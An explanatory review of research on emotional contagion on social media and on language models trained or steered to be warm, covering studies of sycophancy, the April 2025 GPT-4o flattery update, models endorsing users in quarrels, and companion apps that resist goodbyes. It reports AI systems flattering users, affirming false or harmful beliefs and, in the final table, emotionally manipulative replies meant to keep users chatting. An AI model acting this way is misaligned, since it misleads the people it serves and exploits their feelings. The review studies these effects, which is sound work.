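Two other studies looked for contagion without altering anyone's feed. Friends may post similar things because they influence each other or because they were already alike. To separate these explanations, *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, including Kramer, 2014) used rain as a natural experiment. Rain in New York changes what New Yorkers write but does not fall on their friends in a dry city, so any matching change in those friends' posts should have come through the network.

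The researchers examined posts from the 100 largest US cities over 1,180 days. A rainy day reduced positive posts by 1.19% and increased negative posts by 1.16%. Each extra positive post led to an estimated 1.75 more among the writer's friends, and each extra negative post to 1.29 more. By this estimate, a rainy day in New York produced about 1,500 extra negative posts in the city and 700 elsewhere.

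These figures look far larger than those from the 2012 experiment, but they are sums of small changes across all of a person's friends. The estimates stayed about the same when the researchers accounted for posts about the weather, so people were not just passing on complaints about rain. Tomorrow's rain had no effect on today's posts, which also counts in the study's favor. Still, friends elsewhere may respond to news of what the rain caused, such as a spoiled wedding or a canceled flight. The study also used the same word-counting software as the experiment, so it too measured what people expressed.

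The Twitter evidence is weaker. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, followed 3,800 users for a week in September 2014 and collected the tweets each user could have seen in the hour before posting. These tweets were 21.6% negative before a user posted a negative one, compared with a baseline of 17.3%, and 38.9% positive before a user posted a positive one, compared with a baseline of 34.4%.

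Ferrara and Yang built their baseline by pooling all the users' incoming tweets and drawing from the pool at random. This removed any link between the tweets a user received and the ones they wrote, but it also removed the lasting differences between users. Gloomy people who follow other gloomy people would produce the same pattern without influencing each other, and so would football fans who all watched their team lose. Ferrara and Yang acknowledge that they cannot separate contagion from people's tendency to connect with those like themselves, and that users may only pretend to sympathize. They also didn't know which tweets anyone had read.

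### Experiments that asked people how they felt

Better evidence came from experiments that altered feeds with users' consent. Hancock also worked on *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. For a week, the extension showed some users fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and showed others more. Users answered short surveys in the feed about how they felt at that moment.

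On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated themselves about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad than their control group. People who saw more hostile posts rated themselves angrier and sadder than their control group by about as much. Calm and excitement did not change, and a survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions. About 74% of participants, including those in the control groups, noticed no impact on their experience of X. So a reordered feed can change how people feel while they read it, usually without their noticing the reordering. But the groups read different political arguments, so their anger may have been a reaction to what the posts said rather than contagion.

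Hiding unpleasant posts can also make people feel worse, the opposite of what one would expect if negative emotion is contagious. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a browser extension hid rude or disrespectful posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Among the 664 people in the analysis, this worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations, seven times the largest effect in the Facebook experiment. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect. People whose extension hid hostile posts also felt lonelier, perhaps because they missed what their friends were arguing about. They were no more likely than the control groups to report a change in their social media experience.

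That result needs to be replicated, especially since a larger experiment found nothing similar. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new ways of ranking posts on 9,386 people over six months. The new rankings had no overall effect on well-being, although people reported slightly more negative experiences on social media. One ranking pushed hostile posts down the feed, but none was designed simply to hide them.

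### The dispute over consent

Facebook users learned about the 2012 experiment only when the paper came out in June 2014, The Daily Dot reported. Kramer and colleagues had written that everyone who opens an account agrees to Facebook's Data Use Policy, and that this constituted informed consent. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its program for protecting research participants because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, people were outraged mainly because participants had agreed to nothing beyond the terms of service and no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) recounts that one of the researchers received hundreds of emails from worried members of the public. Facebook and Kramer apologized.

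In July 2014 the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, published an editorial expression of concern but did not retract the paper. The editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, explained that the journal requires authors to follow the Common Rule, the US policy on research with human participants. In most cases, that means obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. As a private company, Facebook did not have to comply, but Verma called it "a matter of concern" that the company's methods may not have been fully consistent with those principles.

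Yarkoni thought the anger was misplaced. He argued that Facebook had only removed posts, and that it was always deciding what people saw, usually to make money. He also thought that punishing the company for publishing an experiment would teach it to keep the next one secret. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* describes a group of ethicists who also thought the press had exaggerated the danger and feared a chilling effect on research. Any such effect was incomplete, since Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, later worked with academics on published experiments around the 2020 election.

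Yarkoni is right that the measured effect was tiny, but Facebook could not have known that beforehand. The only condition for inclusion given in the paper is using Facebook in English, so severely depressed people could have been included. His point that Facebook only removed posts is also less reassuring since the 2026 experiment, in which removing posts seems to have made people feel worse. But critics who said Facebook had made thousands of people sad were accepting the paper's least supported claim.

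Asking for consent would not necessarily have ruined the experiment. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues advertised their own experiment as a paid opportunity to improve one's social media experience and did not explain what the extension would do. People who join on those terms know that someone may alter their feed, though they still cannot judge whether a particular change might harm them.

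## Language models made warmer by training or steering

In its 2012 experiment, Facebook could only choose among posts that people's friends had already written. A company that runs a chatbot controls the wording of every reply, and it can make all of them friendlier from one day to the next. The friendlier model's answers may also differ in content, which makes the effect of its tone on users hard to isolate.

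### How developers set a model's tone

The simplest method is a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) gives the instructions for two versions of ChatGPT's voice mode. One was to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and reflect the user's emotions. The other was to be "formal, composed, and efficient" and stay neutral whatever the user felt.

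In fine-tuning, developers continue the model's training on example replies in the style they want. This adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Preference training also adjusts the weights, but it uses pairs of replies to the same message. Somebody marks one reply in each pair as better, and training makes that reply more probable and the other less probable. If the people comparing replies tend to prefer the friendlier one, the model becomes friendlier even if nobody planned it.

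Steering leaves both the weights and the instructions alone. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, the model's internal state *h*. Researchers find a steering vector *v*, a list of the same length that points from cold replies toward warm ones, and add it to the state while the model is running:

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

The strength *α* determines how much of *v* is added to *h*. If *h* and *v* each had two numbers instead of thousands, *h* might be (2, 1) and *v* might be (0.5, −1). An *α* of 1 would then give *h′* = (2.5, 0), an *α* of −1 would give (1.5, 2), and an *α* of 0 would leave *h* unchanged. The later layers use *h′* instead of *h*.

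Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used a form of preference training to find their steering vector, *v*. They used thousands of pairs of replies, each containing a relationship-seeking reply and a more distant one. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more probable and subtracting it made the distant reply more probable.

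Steering suits experiments because users can't easily undo it. When simulated users demanded a different style partway through a conversation, friendliness scores moved by about 4 points on a ten-point scale for models that were only prompted, and by less than 0.25 for the strongly steered model.

### Why a new tone can bring new claims

None of these methods can guarantee that only a model's tone will change. A language model writes a reply one piece at a time, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

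P(reply) = P(*w*₁ | *m*) × P(*w*₂ | *m*, *w*₁) × P(*w*₃ | *m*, *w*₁, *w*₂) × …

Here *m* is everything the model has received, including the system prompt and the user's message, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the words of the reply. A system prompt changes *m*, which appears in every factor. Fine-tuning and preference training change how the model calculates every factor, and steering changes the internal state used in the calculation. No part of the formula deals with tone alone, so any of these methods can affect a date or a diagnosis as well as an expression of sympathy.

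Each word a model writes also affects the ones after it. A reply that opens with "You're right" is more likely to go on to confirm the user's belief than one that opens with "There might be a misunderstanding".

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, suggested that models may also learn the connection between warmth and inaccuracy from people. Kind people often soften hard truths or tell white lies, so warm language and inaccurate claims may occur together in the text that models learn from. In one example, the researchers asked a model they had trained to be warm who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. Its reply contained an apology for an earlier mix-up, the words "You're absolutely right", and the wrong name, John Swinney. Alex Salmond resigned, and Swinney succeeded him.

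The user's tone can change the answer too. In *How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026), people asked GPT-4o to write a company's public statement about a dangerous toy, then asked it to improve the statement twice. Raters who didn't know the tone of the requests scored the improvement on a five-point scale. The average score was 2.84 after neutral requests, 3.70 after praise and 3.53 after anger. Telling the model to be ashamed made no significant difference. People wrote their own requests, so those who expressed anger may also have explained more clearly what was wrong. However, the result held when the researchers adjusted for the length of the request.

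The same experiment included a request for advice on whether the company should warn its customers. The evidence that tone changed this advice is weak because the overall differences were just short of statistical significance, and the abstract and results section are inconsistent about which emotion had which effect.

### Five models trained to be warm

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warmth training makes models less accurate. The version *Nature* published in 2026 has a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, and slightly different figures.

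The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply as if it came from the user's closest friend, with more empathy, reassurance and informal language, but told it to preserve every fact. They checked a random sample of 50 rewritten replies. Then they fine-tuned five models on all the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

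Each model answered 500 trivia questions, 500 questions about common misconceptions, 500 medical exam questions reworded as a relative might ask them, and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Averaged over the five models, warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives rises of 10 to 30 points, which can apply only to particular models or conditions, because the average rise was below 10 points on every task.

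The researchers also expanded each question with a sentence that expressed a feeling, an attitude toward the model or how much was at stake. In some versions the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
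| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap between warm and original models by 60%, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. On average, warm models failed most often when a user was both emotional and mistaken, as Ibrahim and colleagues stress, but adding an emotion to a false belief widened the gap by only about one point. Sadness or a false belief alone produced most of the increase.

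The warm models scored about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

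No users took part in these tests, but human raters judged the fine-tuned models' replies as warmer than the originals. A user would probably notice the warmer tone but could not tell from it that the error rate had gone up.

### Whether warmth or retraining caused the errors

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at some tasks whatever style the examples teach. To test for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and unemotional). The change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Cold models made significantly fewer errors than warm ones in 79% of the comparisons.

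A cold rewrite is not a neutral control, because it teaches a model to give short, factual replies, which may help with factual questions and hide damage from the training itself. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) compared training on warm rewrites with training on the original replies. They used three models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and 15,870 conversations from the same source.

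Both studies include the same tests of trivia, misconceptions and medical knowledge. Averaged over those tests and the three models, Shi's published results show accuracy falling by 6.3 points after training on the original replies and by 5.9 points after training on the warm ones. Warmth therefore made little overall difference to factual accuracy, and training on ordinary replies lowered accuracy by about as much as Ibrahim had attributed to warmth.

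This doesn't explain why the cold models lost so little. Shi's models were small, with 7 to 8 billion weights, and were trained on about ten times as many conversations, so any retraining may have harmed them more. The models that Ibrahim trained to be cold all had 32 billion weights or more.

Shi's experiment also had little chance of detecting an increase in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Before fine-tuning, the three models avoided sycophantic answers only 4% to 6% of the time, so sycophancy had little room to rise. The experiment did not test the warm models on messages from emotional users either, where Ibrahim found a larger loss of accuracy.

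Shi and colleagues then trained models on 4,803 examples closer to the tests. One version was warm throughout, and the other matched its tone to the subject: direct for mathematics, firm with false claims, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The matched version did better in all three model families on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Compared with the original models, uniform warmth lowered honesty scores by 23, 9 and 13 points. In the earlier training run, however, warm versions scored higher on the same test than versions trained on the original replies. Their title therefore claims more than their results support, since the results suggest that warmth does harm only with some training data.

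Warmth prompts had equally uneven effects. One prompt raised Llama's score in mathematics from 39% to 65% but lowered its score in medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. The mathematics score may have risen because the long instructions led the model to write out more of its reasoning. Ibrahim and colleagues also found losses from warmth prompts, but these were smaller and less consistent than the losses from fine-tuning. In a single preliminary run, Shi's team used reinforcement learning to reward a model for empathetic replies. The model became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts.

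The user's emotions affected accuracy even without warmth training. When the researchers surrounded medical questions with expressions of emotion, the original Llama model's score fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes pointed people to crisis services instead of answering.

These results support a narrower claim than either paper's title. Retraining a model for tone can change its answers, but some of that change comes from the retraining rather than the warmth. The strongest evidence that warmth itself reduces accuracy is the larger drop in accuracy with sad or mistaken users, but this still needs to be tested against models trained on the original replies.

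### Asking 2026 models to be accurate, warm or both

The models in those studies are old or small by the standards of late 2026. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It changed only the system prompt, so it did not repeat the fine-tuning experiments, but it scored sycophancy separately from warmth.

Another AI model played a user who favored one answer and pushed for it in different ways over five messages. A third model judged whether the replies gave in without good reason. It also judged whether they acknowledged what the user had shared without exaggerating it or taking over the user's decisions. Human raters agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other.

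With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the 390 conversations designed to test this. They rarely failed to acknowledge the user, except for Grok 4.6, which was the least sycophantic and also the coldest. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model but made every model worse at acknowledging users:

| Model and system prompt | Sycophantic conversations | Failures to acknowledge the user |
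|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |

The accuracy prompt also asked for a neutral style, so some coldness is unsurprising. But in a smaller test, an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of four models worse at acknowledging users. In these cases, instructions about content changed the tone, the reverse of what happened in the warmth experiments.

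The researchers also wrote a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. It cut sycophancy to 8.2% in GPT-6-Astra and 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash, with at most two failures to acknowledge the user in 110 conversations. The researchers had tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the result shows that a current model can contradict people kindly when instructed to, even though kindness and agreement otherwise tend to occur together.

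### Four replies to one sad user

To find out whether users respond to the warmth or the agreement, an experiment has to vary the two separately. Suppose a user writes that she has had a miserable week with a cold and that antibiotics will clear it up. Antibiotics don't work on colds, which viruses cause. She could receive any of four replies:

- **Plain and correct:** "Antibiotics don't work on colds."
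- **Warm and correct:** "I'm sorry you've had such a rough week. Antibiotics won't help with a cold, unfortunately."
- **Plain and incorrect:** "Antibiotics will clear up a cold."
- **Warm and incorrect:** "I'm sorry you've had such a rough week. You're right, antibiotics will clear it up."

Now suppose that researchers show each reply to a different group of similar users, who then rate their mood from 0 to 100. These average ratings are invented:

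| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 40 | 46 |
| **Warm** | 52 | 66 |

A warm tone improves mood by 12 points (52 − 40) when the reply is correct and by 20 points (66 − 46) when it is incorrect, an average of 16 points.

Agreeing with the false belief improves mood by 46 − 40 = 6 points in a plain reply and by 66 − 52 = 14 points in a warm one. The average effect of content is (6 + 14) ÷ 2 = 10 points.

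The interaction is the difference between the two effects of warmth, 20 − 12 = 8 points. In this example, warmth improves people's mood more when it comes with the answer they wanted to hear.

A study that compares only the plain correct reply with the warm incorrect one finds a difference of 66 − 40 = 26 points. This is the sum of the two average effects, 16 + 10, but the study cannot separate them, because warmth or agreement alone could account for all 26 points. It also cannot detect the interaction. Most importantly for a designer, it omits the warm correct reply, which provides 12 of the 26 points without misleading the user about antibiotics.

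A study that includes all four replies also needs enough people to detect the interaction. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the study needs about 13 people per reply for an 80% chance of detecting the 16-point effect of tone, but nearly 200 per reply for the same chance of detecting the 8-point interaction. The interaction is half as large, and its estimate is twice as uncertain because it subtracts one difference from another.

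*The Decision to Verify* (2026) used this kind of design to study when people check a chatbot's answers. The researchers generated a correct and an incorrect plain answer to each question, then had a warm chatbot rewrite both while keeping the facts the same. Every warm answer began with "Amazing question!" and included emotional words and emojis. This does not fully separate warmth from content, since praise for the question adds information that is not in the plain answer.

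### Four weeks with a more or less friendly model

Kirk and colleagues built their steering vector for the largest of these trials on people. They recruited 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. Participants talked to Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, between April and June 2025. The researchers randomly set the steering strength, *α*, to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each person. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal topics, and half discussed British politics. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

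At positive doses, the model behaved more like a companion. It joked, expressed feelings, talked about itself and sometimes claimed to have lived through things. At negative doses, it was formal and impersonal.

People who discussed emotional topics rated their mood just before and after each conversation. On a scale from 0 to 100, positive doses left them feeling 2.5 points better on average than negative doses did. This benefit shrank with repetition, and the published slopes imply that it fell from about 3.3 points at the start of the month to about 1.8 at the end.

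Participants also found the friendly versions more engaging, by 11 points in the first session but only 4 in the twentieth. They never rated these versions as more helpful.

The results for attachment were different. People with a friendly version felt more understood (by 10 points), more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future (by 6 points), and sadder when the week's conversations ended (by 6 points). This sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The effects peaked at a dose of 0.5, and people found the friendliest version less appealing. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as friendly as their model at a dose of 0.28.

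The researchers also looked for people who, over time, liked the model less but felt sadder when conversations ended. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a distant one, one more would show it. The main analysis counted any upward or downward trend, however slight, so it includes people who barely changed.

After four weeks, friendly and distant versions had the same effect on emotional health, a combined measure of wellbeing, anxiety and depression. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but very small average effects. Social health didn't differ significantly either. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

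In tests without participants, Kirk and colleagues found that sycophancy also rose steadily with the dose, from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but people with friendlier versions probably still received more agreement. In terms of the antibiotics example, the trial is closer to comparing plain correct replies with warm incorrect ones than to testing warmth alone. The extra 2.5 points of mood could come from the jokes and sympathy or from more frequent agreement.

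The friendly versions also claimed feelings and experiences that a language model may not have. After a month with them, people were about 5 points more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious. They may have been responding to these claims as much as to the friendly tone.

Participants could perceive the friendliness. In a separate test with 297 people, ratings of how warm, sociable and personal the model seemed rose steadily as the model was made friendlier. In the main trial, people with friendly versions rated them 14 points closer to a friend. But each person had only one version, so they could not compare it with another.

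Participants were less accurate about the source of their impressions. Some had a version of the model with no memory of earlier conversations, yet they rated its memory of them 13 points higher when it was friendly than when it was distant. They seem to have taken friendliness as a sign that the model remembered them, a misattribution like the ones Schwarz and Clore studied. The researchers obtained consent beforehand and explained the purpose of the trial at the end.

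### Text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They instructed the neutral voice to be "formal, composed, and efficient" and the engaging voice to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating".

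These instructions also affected content, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. They told the engaging voice to express feelings and reflect the user's emotions, and the neutral voice to focus on accurate information. Comparing either voice with text also changes the medium. The trial is therefore a better test of whole products than of tone.

People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. After adjusting for this difference, the researchers found that both voice groups ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group. The coefficients for loneliness were −0.03 for the engaging voice and −0.04 for the neutral one, so the livelier personality had no apparent advantage there. The adjustment is questionable because the voices probably caused people to use the chatbot for longer. If that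 extra time does any harm, holding time constant removes the harm from the comparison.

People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialized less with other people. Among heavy users, the advantages of voice faded, and the neutral voice was associated with less socializing and more compulsive use than text. But people chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but every group had a chatbot, so the drop could reflect the season or the holidays.

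Participants knew whether they were typing or talking. Those who talked had no direct way of knowing what instructions ChatGPT had been given, because they heard only one of the two personalities and ChatGPT doesn't display its system prompt.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial with the same three versions of ChatGPT and the same choice of topics. Participants were asked before and after the trial whom they would turn to with personal issues. The paper concludes that emotional support from AI shifts these preferences even in people who didn't choose it.

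### Better moods without a better tone

Chatbots can improve people's moods for reasons other than tone. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), people rated their feelings before and after conversations with one of two chatbots for managing stress. One chatbot used data from a wearable, and the other was a control. People felt better and calmer after talking to either one, with similar improvements. The researchers suggest that both chatbots helped because they guided people through reflection and taught brief skills from dialectical behavior therapy, a treatment for intense emotions.

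In the group whose chatbot used wearable data, heart rates averaged 76 beats a minute during conversations and about 80 in the hours before and after. The researchers do not attribute the difference to the chatbot, because they had no comparable data from the control group and people may have been sitting still while they chatted.

Other recent work measures users' impressions of a chatbot instead of their mood. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compared eight chatbots that differed in attitude, authority and style of reasoning. The differences had small effects on how risky and well-meaning the chatbots seemed, and a medium effect on how competent they seemed. Trust did not differ significantly. Style of reasoning affects which arguments a reply contains, so even these modest effects may be partly due to what the replies said.

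## Assistants that flatter users or discourage them from leaving

Researchers built most of the overly agreeable models described so far for experiments, but in April 2025 OpenAI released one to the public by mistake. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made its replies so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

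### The GPT-4o update

Just after the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed itself in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* for relying too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) detailed the training, the tests and the warnings.

OpenAI trains its model further before each update. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like a reply. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and made other changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own. In an early assessment, however, OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which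 had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs signal is the main suspected cause, but this has not been proven because OpenAI made several changes at once.

Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares the results, those users seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some of the employees who try out each model by hand said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than these impressions and released the model.

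The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model to earn this kind of approval, so the model was likely to do well on the test.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. OpenAI said the model had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. This suggests that it could intensify whatever mood a user was already in.

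### Whether one user could tell from one reply

Many people noticed GPT-4o's flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's own forum, complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and quoted a reply that called the user "divine and chosen". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that somebody who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations and got lines celebrating hunger. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in a post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists had already contacted him about the story.

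These replies were extreme, and at least one was prompted by a person testing the model. Most flattery is harder to identify. If a chatbot calls a business plan promising, the plan may be promising. To recognize the praise as inflated, the person who wrote the plan needs something to compare it with, such as last week's model, the reply to a much worse plan, or other people's screenshots. The public made those comparisons over a weekend. Users in the A/B test had less to compare, and they rated the model well. OpenAI had not announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle.

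A sudden change is also easier to notice than a steady tendency. The critical commentary *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* points out that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while before the update made this worse. Returning to the previous version therefore undid the worsening but left the earlier tendency in place.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) documents that older habit in a study of 11 models, including a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers studied what they call social sycophancy, approving of the user rather than agreeing with a particular claim. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, it flatters the user by contradicting them.

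The researchers first collected 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, along with answers from Reddit users and professional columnists. Of the human answers that took a clear position, 39% endorsed the advice seeker's behavior. The paper reports that the AI models' average was 48% higher, apparently meaning percentage points, which would make it 87%. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document.

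Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. This is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks, because the models had to choose between two verdicts and choosing at random would have favored the poster half the time. To show flattery rather than poor judgment, the models would have to err more often in the poster's favor than against it. When the models could answer freely, they sided with the poster 56% of the time, according to the 2025 preprint of the same paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues.

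Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured how such endorsement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either sided with the poster or didn't. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own, such as one about leaving somebody out, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behavior either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

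After discussing real quarrels, people whose model took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. The differences were larger for imagined conflicts, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for making amends. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote letters to the other person, and they apologized or admitted fault in 75% of these after a disapproving reply from the model and in 50% after a flattering one.

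No group received a neutral reply, because the researchers had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving model, which told people they had behaved unacceptably. The flattering model was the more realistic of the two, since it endorsed people about as often as GPT-4o and GPT-5 do without special instructions. Nobody knows who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some of the people who became more sure of themselves may have been right.

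One of the experiments with imagined conflicts separated tone from content, as the antibiotics example requires. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite both the flattering and the disapproving replies in the voice of a close friend without changing the content, and 804 people each read one of the four versions. Endorsement changed how people judged the conflict, but the friendly voice had no significant effect on their judgments or their willingness to make amends. With about 200 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small effect of tone. It also didn't measure mood, which a friendly voice may well affect.

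### What the flattered users missed

Participants could read every word of the replies, and they rated the flattering ones 9% to 15% higher in quality than the disapproving ones. They also trusted the flattering model more, and their average rating of how likely they were to return with similar questions was 13% higher. That last rating is the main evidence for the "dependence" in the paper's title, which is a strong word for an intention stated after one session.

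Cheng and colleagues write that participants frequently described the flattering model as objective, fair or honest, but in the preprint's count only 7% of written reflections on that model mentioned objectivity, compared with 8% for the disapproving model. People who thought a model was biased may not have mentioned it. The experiment that asked everybody about objectivity provides better evidence. It found that flattery had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. Telling people that the advice came from an AI rather than a human made them trust it less but did not significantly reduce the effect of flattery on their judgments.

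The flattering model also mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often than the disapproving model did, and raised that person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies. A user may notice praise and discount it, but it is much harder to notice that a reply doesn't mention why a friend might feel hurt, especially for someone who came to the chatbot because they couldn't see the friend's side. The researchers suggest that this lack of attention to the other person is one reason people became less willing to make amends, but their analysis was exploratory.

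### Messages that answer a goodbye

Companion apps sell conversation with an artificial friend or partner. Many make money from subscriptions, advertising or purchases in the app, so they earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave. Users often say goodbye first, and did so in 12% to 23% of conversations in existing records from three chatbots. For some of the longest conversations, the share was more than half.

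The researchers then tested six popular apps. Their abstract refers to 1,200 "real farewells", but GPT-4o played the user. In each of 200 trials per app, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with the app, the researchers sent a goodbye chosen at random from a list, and two people classified the reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one of six emotional tactics to delay the user, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes well-being and belongs to a company with a legally stated public purpose, used none of them.

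To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a plain farewell or with one of five messages taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time after the reply | Average messages sent |
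|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Suggesting it is too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressing for an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hinting at something more | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
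| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

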